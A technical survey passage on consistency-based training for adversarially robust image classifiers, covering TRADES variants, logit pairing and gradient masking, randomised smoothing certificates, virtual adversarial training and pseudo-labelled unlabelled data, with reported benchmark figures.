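ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a typical prediction gives most of them almost no probability. Wu and colleagues found that TRADES became unstable on ImageNet and failed to converge. They think this is because the KL term sums contributions from every class, so the many unlikely classes dominate it even though they don't affect which class the model picks. They add that Zhang and colleagues proved the bound behind TRADES tight only for two classes.

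Unlikely classes can contribute a lot to the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives one class 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among 999 others, and an attack leaves the 0.9 unchanged but makes half of the others ten times as likely as the rest. The KL divergence is then 0.055, more than half of its value in the running example, although nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

Wu and colleagues point out that very small values of q_i in the denominator make KL sensitive to unlikely classes. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probabilities, but it is a less convincing explanation of the failure to converge, because training acts through the logits. The gradient for each logit is q_i − p_i, which is tiny whenever both probabilities are tiny, so the combined effect of the unlikely classes is limited by their total probability. That total may be large for a robust ImageNet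 model, whose predictions are often uncertain, so the explanation could still be right, but the failure to converge doesn't prove it.

Wu and colleagues replaced KL with a loss that pulls the network's internal features for an attacked image closer to those of its clean version than to those of other images. They kept cross-entropy on the attacked image. With a 50-layer network on ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 50.81% under standard AT to 53.29%. Accuracy under a 1,000-step targeted PGD attack, which pushes the model toward one particular wrong class, rose from 37.74% to 39.59%.

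Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, kept KL and changed how it works. They proved that its gradient is the same as that of two simpler losses added together:

- a cross-entropy that treats p as a fixed target and moves q towards it;
- a weighted squared distance that treats the logits behind q as fixed and moves those behind p towards them.

The squared distance compares gaps between pairs of logits, so adding a constant to every logit has no effect. Each pair of classes is weighted by p_j p_k, the product of their probabilities, so pairs of likely classes count most. If the model misclassifies the image, the pairs with the most weight involve the class it wrongly predicted.

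Cui and colleagues made two changes. They let the squared distance move the attacked logits as well as the clean ones, and they replaced the image's own probabilities in the weights with the average prediction for all training images of its correct class. They tested both on CIFAR-100, starting from a strengthened version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's parameters during training:

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
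|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Squared distance moves both sides | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Both changes | 65.76% | 31.91% |

Nearly all of the 1.6-point gain under AutoAttack came with the class averages. These averages depend on the correct label, which TRADES uses only in its cross-entropy on clean inputs. Like MART, the method improves on TRADES by using the label in the consistency term. When training also used tens of millions of generated images, the advantage over an earlier method trained on the same kind of data was smaller, at 0.35 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 points on CIFAR-10.

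### Adversarial logit pairing

Before TRADES, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added the squared distance between the logits of a clean image and its adversarial example to the training loss, which appeared to solve a much harder problem. They argued that standard adversarial training teaches a model to give both images the same label, but doesn't teach it that an attacked image of a cat is more like the original image than like other images of cats. They also tried KL divergence in both directions on MNIST and got better results with the logit distance. They suggest this is partly because the gradient of KL can become very small.

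Their main result was on ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. Earlier defences had reached at most 1.5% accuracy under targeted attacks. Their own adversarial training, on a mixture of clean and attacked images, reached 3.9%, and logit pairing reached 27.9%. None of the attacks in this test took more than ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attack's target class on 98.6% of the images. When any wrong class counted as a successful attack, accuracy was 0.1%, about the same as for an undefended network.

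The penalty had mainly made the attack slower. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier, and lower close to the original image. PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. This gradient masking differs from the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein describe, because the gradient exists but following it often leads to a small local peak.

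Two facts limit what this re-evaluation proves. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model had also learned to classify from clean images only, whereas the paper mainly recommended adding logit pairing to adversarial training.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested that combination too. They varied the number and size of the PGD steps and restarted the attack from many random points. On Tiny ImageNet with ε = 16/255 and targeted attacks, they found:

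| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released logit-pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Clean images, with logit pairing | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Half clean, half attacked | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half clean, half attacked, with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| Attacked images only, with logit pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

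The released model had the highest score under the weak attack and one of the lowest under the strong one. Adding logit pairing to training on a mixture of clean and attacked images raised robust accuracy by 4.1 points. When all the training images were attacked, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. Results on the other datasets varied. On CIFAR-10, logit pairing without adversarial training had 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for training on a mixture. On MNIST, adding logit pairing to full adversarial training lowered robust accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from an attack that is still too weak.

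Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither compares two versions of the same image, so there is little reason to expect either to make predictions consistent inside a ball. Yet both did surprisingly well against PGD, which Kannan and colleagues took as a promising sign.

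Mosbach and colleagues trained their own versions on MNIST. Under the usual 40-step attack, robust accuracy was 70.6% for logit squeezing and 62.4% for clean logit pairing. An attack with 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts reduced these to 5.0% and 4.1%, while standard adversarial training fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. For some images, PGD found an error from very few starting points, so those images would usually have counted as robust under an attack with a single start.

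### When the attack finds too little

Any consistency loss that relies on an attack measures only the largest disagreement the attack found, which may be well below the largest in the ball. Training can reduce this loss by making the predictions more alike throughout the ball or by making the worst points harder to find. Nothing in the loss favors the first, so a steady fall during training is weak evidence of consistency.

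TRADES passes the checks that the released logit-pairing model failed. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered its robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Zhang and colleagues also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, ahead of about 2,000 submissions. Attackers there saw only the predicted labels, so misleading gradients could not have been the main reason the defending model succeeded.

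Adding steps to one kind of attack still doesn't find every weakness. On CIFAR-100, the strengthened TRADES model of Cui and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 36.01% under PGD-10 and 35.84% under PGD-20. The small drop suggests that more PGD steps would have little effect, but AutoAttack lowered the accuracy to 30.29%.

Attacks that don't use the model's gradients can miss weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues argue that MART doesn't rely on gradient masking, partly because SPSA did no better against it than PGD. SPSA estimates the direction of each step by comparing the loss at randomly altered inputs, but on a bumpy loss surface this estimate can be as misleading as the exact gradient. When Mosbach and colleagues ran SPSA from a single starting point on their logit-squeezing model for MNIST, they measured a robust accuracy of 54.1%, though the true figure was at most 5.0%.

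## Worst-case and average consistency

Every consistency loss needs a rule for choosing which points to compare. TRADES trains for worst-case consistency, using an attack to look for the point in the ball where the prediction differs most from the clean one. A rule that takes less compute is to add random noise to the image and penalise disagreement there. This trains for average consistency, or agreement at a typical random point. A model can have almost perfect average consistency even if an adversarial example lies very close to the image.

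### When 99.9% of the ball agrees

Suppose a flat decision boundary cuts through the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around an image of a cat. The model predicts "cat" on the image's side of the boundary and "dog" on the other. If each image consisted of only two numbers, the ball would be a disc. A boundary 98.6% of the way from the centre to the edge would cut off 0.1% of the disc's area, so the model would predict "cat" on the other 99.9%. An attacker would have to move the image almost the full distance ε to reach the "dog" region.

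A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A random point in the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the image usually lies close to the surface, but its displacement is spread across so many dimensions that its movement in any one direction has a standard deviation of only about 0.018ε. One random point in a thousand moves more than 3.09 standard deviations towards the boundary, so a flat boundary that cuts off 0.1% of the ball is 0.056ε from the image. The model's prediction is the same on the other 99.9% of the ball, but an attacker can change it by moving the image 5.6% of the allowed distance. With ε = 0.5, that equals a change of about seven brightness levels in a single value.

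Random testing would often miss this weakness. A test of 1,000 random points has a 37% chance of finding no "dog" prediction. If the boundary were halfway to the edge, fewer than one point in 10^190 would lie beyond it, but an attacker could still reach it easily.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) distinguishes the smallest change to an input that alters its label, across all directions, from the smallest change that does so along one randomly chosen direction. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the change along a random direction typically must be about 80 times as large.

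### Stability training

Consistency training first used random noise to counter accidental changes to images. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) wanted to make networks robust to JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. In their example, two neighbouring video frames look identical, but the network gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one and 63% in the other.

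Their loss for one image is

L(x) + α · D( f(x), f(x + noise) )

where L is the ordinary loss on the clean image, α is a weight and D measures the difference between the two outputs. For classification, D is the cross-entropy between the clean and noisy predictions. TRADES later used the same structure, with an attack in place of the noise.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately left the noisy copy out of the ordinary loss. When they trained an image-ranking network on noisy copies as normal examples, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with a noise level of 0.1 and 5,065 with 0.2. Stability training avoided this drop. In a test on 650,000 images paired with distorted copies and 900,000 pairs of dissimilar images, it improved the network's recognition of near-duplicates under all three kinds of distortion.

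*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet, and included adversarial examples among the distortions. Stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific transformations and was more robust to distortions that were not used in training. These results are useful for ordinary image processing, but they don't show that the ball around an input contains no adversarial examples.

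### Randomised smoothing

Average consistency can give a guarantee for a whole ball if the way the model makes predictions also changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts from a base classifier f, which can be any classifier, and runs it on many noisy copies of the image. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every value. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f is most likely to return for a noisy copy.

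Let p_A be the probability that f returns this class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g makes the same prediction at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If p_A rises to 0.99 and p_B falls to 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16.

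The proof works because an attacker who moves x by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how quickly the votes can change. With two classes, the votes change fastest when f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that worst case, the leading class's share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.3 lowers the top class's share to 0.75 at worst, and moving it by 0.64 can lower the share to 0.50, where the prediction can change to the other class. These bounds hold for every base classifier with the same p_A, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

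In the cat example, the classifier predicts "cat" on 99.9% of the ball of radius 0.5, even though the flat boundary is only 0.028 from the image. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, far outside that ball, and just 52.2% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side. The formula then gives a radius of 0.028, the exact distance to the boundary. Agreement on 90% of the noisy copies is therefore a much stronger requirement than agreement on 99.9% of the ball.

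### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and guess that the most common class is the leading one.
2. Run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often this class appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound for p_A. Otherwise, abstain.

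The last step assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to the runner-up. The resulting radius is valid but sometimes smaller than necessary. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both probabilities can give a positive radius even when p_A is below one half. For example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2, it gives a radius of 0.18, whereas the simpler version gives no positive radius.

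The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the procedure can report a radius of at most about 3.8σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Ordinary predictions need far fewer copies. An ImageNet prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which the procedure returns the correct class and a radius of at least r. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level σ for each radius. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise. The clean accuracy of the three models was 67%, 57% and 44%, respectively.

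### A consistency loss for smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier with cross-entropy on noisy images. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty on disagreement between the noisy predictions:

λ · average over noise of KL( p̄ ‖ p(x + noise) ) + η · H(p̄)

Here p̄ is the mean of the noisy predictions and H is entropy. The first term (KL divergence) pulls each noisy prediction towards the mean. The second term discourages the model from giving every class the same probability, which would also make its predictions consistent. When Jeong and Shin left out this entropy term, a large λ often led to such uniform predictions.

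Training estimates the mean prediction from only two noisy copies of each image. If the predictions are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the mean is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The KL divergences between the mean and the two predictions are 0.029 and 0.023, which average 0.026, and the entropy of the mean is 0.898. With λ = 10 and η = 0.5, the penalty is 10 × 0.026 + 0.5 × 0.898 = 0.71. If the first class is correct, the average cross-entropy on the two copies adds 0.52 to the loss.

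If all the noisy predictions for an image are the same, p_A is one and the radius has no limit. As in TRADES, cross-entropy is needed to make the shared prediction correct. Unlike stability training, the method applies cross-entropy to the noisy images, the only inputs the base classifier receives when the smoothed model makes a prediction.

Jeong and Shin compared their loss with two more expensive methods. SmoothAdv runs adversarial training on an approximation of the smoothed classifier, and MACER directly maximises an approximate certified radius. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5, they measured:

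| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| Noisy images, with consistency loss | 64.3% | 50.6% | 36.2% | 22.8% | 8.7 |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 41.4% | 23.9% | 9.6% | – |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 |
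| SmoothAdv, tuned, with consistency loss | 52.3% | 45.1% | 37.8% | 29.9% | – |

The consistency loss raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 14.2 points and took less than twice the training time. When training already included attacks on the smoothed classifier, the loss added at most 0.8 points at the radii shown. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 37% to 44%, about the same as SmoothAdv's 43%. With σ = 1.0, it lowered accuracy slightly at radii up to 1.0 and raised it only at larger radii.

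One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2020) objected that the results came from single training runs and that MACER was better on clean images and at small radii. MACER does have higher clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, with 79.5% against 77.8%. Chance could explain part of the small gains over SmoothAdv, but it is unlikely to explain the larger gain over training on noisy images alone.

Too much weight on consistency produces the constant classifier again. In the June 2020 version of the paper, which used a slightly different loss, a model trained on MNIST with λ = 35 had a clean accuracy of 81.6%. With λ = 40, accuracy was 11.3%, about chance, at every radius up to 2.5.

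### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Many papers in this field rank methods by average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a constant classifier can get an arbitrarily high average if the procedure uses enough noisy copies. The average is also more sensitive to improvements on images that are already easy. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

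Sun and colleagues found that methods with a better average, including Jeong and Shin's, did worse than plain noise training on hard images. They then trained on noisy images but discarded the hard ones, gave more weight to the easy ones and searched for harmful noise. This achieved the highest average radius of the methods they compared on CIFAR-10. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. By that measure, their CIFAR-10 results are:

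| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Jeong and Shin | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 16.6% |
| CAT-RS (2023) | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

The consistency loss provides most of the gain from these training methods at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, but it lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points. When Sun and colleagues strengthened plain noise training by using four noisy copies of each image, the advantage of the consistency loss at radius 0.25 shrank to 0.7 points.

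Methods that remove the noise before classification have reached much higher accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies, gives ImageNet accuracies of 79% at radius 0, 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. Its lead over the 2020 results could come from the diffusion model rather than from a classifier that learned to be more consistent.

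*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, it gives 76.1% at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. These radii are not comparable with ℓ2 radii, and they carry a guarantee like that of Cohen and colleagues only if the calculation accounts for the error in the linear approximation.

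### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier may still have adversarial examples very close to the image. It covers one input, one norm and one radius, and with the usual settings it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It guarantees that the prediction stays constant within the radius, but that prediction may be incorrect. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker inside the certified radius may still make the votes almost equal, which causes the practical version of g to abstain because it uses a limited number of copies.

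The choice of norm affects comparisons with adversarial training. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the image, so an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the whole ball. Jeong and Shin's model with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 16.1% at radius 1.75, while standard adversarial training scored 44.04% under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests.

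These two numbers don't show which model is more robust. The 16.1% is a lower limit, apart from the small chance of error, and the smoothed model may resist attacks on many images it can't certify. The 44.04% is an upper limit, as attack-based scores always are.

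## Which prediction the model should agree with

A consistency loss also needs a reference, the prediction that the other prediction has to match. If the reference is wrong, the loss can train the model to repeat the mistake throughout the ball. Researchers have used four main references: the model's current prediction for the clean image, a label that another classifier assigned before robust training began, an average of the model's past predictions, and the output of a second network whose parameters are a running average of the model's. They differ in how often they are wrong and in whether the rest of the loss can correct them.

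### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, used the model's own prediction as the reference more than three years before TRADES did. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary images when few of the training images have labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, give the full method, known as VAT. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled images plus, for every image with or without a label,

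α · max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) )

where r is the perturbation, measured in the ℓ2 norm, and α is a weight. The current prediction p(x) acts as a "virtual" label. VAT treats it as a constant during the update, so the penalty moves the prediction at x + r towards p(x) but not the reverse. In TRADES, the penalty moves both.

As in TRADES, the search for r can't start at the clean image, where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The most damaging small perturbation lies along the leading eigenvector of H, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, so VAT finds this direction without computing H:

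1. Draw a random direction d of length one.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d (Miyato and colleagues use 10⁻⁶) and compute the gradient of the KL divergence there. This gradient is proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale the gradient to length one and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if necessary, then multiply d by ε to get r.

Suppose an image has only two values, and H has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and zeros elsewhere. Starting from d = (0.6, 0.8), one repetition gives (0.95, 0.32) and two give (0.997, 0.083), close to the worst direction (1, 0). The calculation uses no labels. One repetition was enough in the experiments, and training took at most three times as long as usual.

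Miyato and colleagues also trained models on the random direction from step 1, which gives average instead of worst-case consistency. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 18.56% for random directions and 14.87% for VAT. With 100 labelled MNIST images, the errors were 6.81% and 1.36%.

VAT has no way to detect a wrong virtual label. If the model classifies an unlabelled truck as a ship, the penalty makes it predict "ship" more firmly for nearby inputs. Labelled examples can still correct the mistake indirectly. Miyato and colleagues show this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first, the decision boundary ran through clusters of similar points, where the penalty was large. Training pushed the boundary out of the clusters, and the labelled points then determined the class of the points around them. A cluster that starts entirely on the wrong side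 of the boundary, with no labelled point to correct it, would probably stay there.

### Unlabelled images in robust training

In 2019, several groups independently asked whether unlabelled images could replace labelled ones in adversarial training. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tried two references for the unlabelled images:

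- With online targets, the reference is the model's current clean prediction, as in VAT, but a multi-step PGD attack chooses the perturbation.
- With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images first assigns a pseudo-label to each unlabelled image. Standard AT then uses the pseudo-labels as if they were true.

A wrong pseudo-label does more harm on an individual image than a wrong online target. In the earlier example, the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the attacked one is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the second class is correct. The online loss raises the first class's probability under attack only to 0.7, whereas a pseudo-label for the first class would push it towards one. However, pseudo-labels come from a classifier trained only for accuracy, which usually makes fewer mistakes than a robust one.

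Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed those of up to 32,000 more. On SVHN, they kept 1,000 labels and used up to 60,000 unlabelled images, with a smaller ε of 0.01. Robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5% | 66.0% |
| With unlabelled images, both kinds of target | 54.1% | 84.4% |
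| With true labels for all the images | 55.5% | 86.2% |

The paper claims that the unlabelled images provided more than 97% of the improvement that true labels would have given, but its own numbers give 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. The 97% appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies, which includes the accuracy the model already had without the extra images.

On CIFAR-10, online targets alone raised robust accuracy by 12.9 points. Fixed targets did clearly better when there were many unlabelled images, and combining them with online targets worked best. On SVHN, the two performed about equally well.

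Uesato and colleagues then made the pseudo-labels worse by training the labelling classifier on fewer images. Its error rate rose from 7% to 48%, but robust accuracy hardly changed until the error rate passed 23%. Even at 48%, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point of label error. Uesato and colleagues think the unlabelled images mainly make the model more stable. A model trained to predict "ship" throughout the ball around an image of a truck doesn't get better at recognising that truck, but it may still learn to ignore small perturbations in other images.

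Pseudo-labels cause a different problem when an image belongs to none of the classes. Uesato and colleagues took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results. They kept the images found by searching for the CIFAR-10 class names, removed near-duplicates of test images, and ranked the rest by a classifier's confidence. The table compares their models with TRADES, which used only CIFAR-10. MultiTargeted is a stronger attack.

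| Extra images | Network | Clean | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | WideResNet-34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| 100,000 | WideResNet-34 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| 200,000 | WideResNet-34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| 500,000 | WideResNet-34 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| 200,000 | WideResNet-106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

With 500,000 images, accuracy fell on every measure. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of images from outside the ten classes. On the same network, using 200,000 images raised accuracy over TRADES by 5.1 points under the weaker attack but only 0.8 under the stronger one. Most of the 3.7-point improvement the paper reports under MultiTargeted came with the deeper network.

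In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, another of these groups, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), also used 500,000 unlabelled images from the same collection and got better results. They beat the best earlier robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 by more than five points, both under several strong attacks and in certified accuracy with randomised smoothing. Their method, robust self-training, also uses fixed pseudo-labels, but with the TRADES loss instead of standard AT. So the number of images can't be what hurt Uesato and colleagues' model. The selection of the images is a more likely cause, although the loss and other training details also differed. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues gained 4 to 10 points from extra unlabelled images, within one point of the gain from the same images with labels.

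Many researchers now get extra images from generative models instead of the web. Cui and colleagues used tens of millions of them, far more than web searches supplied in 2019. An image generated for a requested class comes with a label, but otherwise a classifier has to assign one. Either label can be wrong, so training still needs a good reference. A better consistency loss may help less with generated images, since Cui and colleagues' advantage over an earlier method fell below half a point when both used them.

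### Pseudo-labels and clean accuracy

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, compared the model's own predictions with pseudo-labels on the same 500,000 images. All the models were WideResNet-28-10 networks, tested on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.2% | 0.8% |
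| Standard AT | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Unlabelled images, own predictions | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Unlabelled images, pseudo-labels with standard AT | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Unlabelled images, pseudo-labels with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the model's own predictions as the reference, half a million extra images raised robust accuracy by only 1.1 points over TRADES and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8. With pseudo-labels and the TRADES loss, the same images raised robust accuracy by 7.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.7. The accuracy of the reference may explain the difference, since an ordinary classifier is wrong on about one test image in twenty and a robust one on about one in six. Pseudo-labels also give the model a classification target on the clean unlabelled images, which consistency alone does not. The gain over standard AT is less certain, because the 45.8% in the table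 is the result Mądry and colleagues published before early stopping became common.

Raghunathan and colleagues use linear regression to explain why training for consistency can lower clean accuracy even when every altered example has the right target. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights 1, 0.2 and 1.2. Its only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1.2, and one altered version, (1, 1, 0), has the same target. Of the weights that fit its data, each ordinary model takes those with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose also that the inputs are uncorrelated in the population, and that the average square is 1 for the first input and 10 for the second.

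| Model | Weights | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| Original example only | 0, 0, 1.2 | 1.40 |
| Original and altered example | 0.6, 0.6, 1.2 | 1.76 |
| Robust self-training | 1.09, 0.11, 1.2 | 0.09 |

Fitting the altered example requires the first two weights to add up to 1.2. The ordinary rule divides this equally between them, which makes the second weight too large. Errors in that weight have a large effect on predictions because the second input varies most. Robust self-training also fits both examples, but keeps predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the first model's. It therefore puts most of the change into the first weight, which affects those predictions least.

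The reference in this example is a poor model, with an error of 1.40, yet the robust model trained to match its predictions is much better. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training produces a model whose clean error is no higher than the reference's and whose robust error equals its own clean error. Neural networks have no such guarantee. In the CIFAR-10 table, the best clean accuracy with pseudo-labels and adversarial training is 91.8%, compared with 95.2% for the undefended network.

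### How many images robustness requires

The theoretical case for unlabelled data comes from a simple model that Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues introduced in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yθ\* and standard deviation σ. The vector θ\* has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ is at most of order d^(1/4).

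A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. The best weights are θ\*. Multiplying a single labelled example by its label gives a noisy estimate of θ\* that is accurate enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

An attacker who may change every input by ε can lower the classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise in the estimated weights increases this sum, so the attacker can lower the score further. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. Roughly, the classifier is robust once εσ/√n falls below some constant, which requires n to be of order ε²σ², or ε²√d at the largest allowed σ.

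Schmidt and colleagues proved that any algorithm's robust error stays close to 50% with fewer than about ε²√d/log d labelled examples. For a fixed ε, robust learning can therefore need about √d/log d times as many labelled examples as ordinary learning.

Uesato and colleagues prove that most of these examples don't need labels. One labelled example and order ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. They build a first classifier from the labelled example, use it to assign pseudo-labels, multiply each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and average the results. If 1% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, those inputs enter the average with the wrong sign and shrink the estimate to roughly 0.98θ\*. A shorter vector in the same direction gives the same predictions. Carmon and colleagues also prove that self-training in this model can reach high robust accuracy with only as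 many labels as high clean accuracy requires.

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55 and √d/log d is about 7. These aren't estimates of how many images a network needs, because the theorems leave their constants unspecified and real images don't follow two normal distributions. But the theorems do show why pseudo-labels can be useful even when some are wrong. The first classifier only needs to be right most of the time, because enough independent inputs can make up for its mistakes.

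### Augmented copies are not new images

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, apply this result to consistency training without extra data. They state in Theorem 1 that a "Gaussian CR" (consistency regularisation) estimator can close the gap between clean and robust error with order √d unlabelled points. Its formula, which Uesato and colleagues also used, averages inputs multiplied by their pseudo-labels and does not compare predictions for two versions of an input.

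The proof uses the earlier theorem directly, so it assumes that the unlabelled points are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that adversarial training conventionally excludes additional data, and that in practice researchers therefore use an augmented copy of each training image instead of a new image.

Copies can't reduce noise as the proof requires. Averaging 100 independent inputs reduces the noise to a tenth of that in one input, but the average of 100 copies of one input has as much noise as the original, or more if the copying adds some. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also applies, within their model, to every algorithm that starts from n labelled examples, including one that begins by making altered copies of them.

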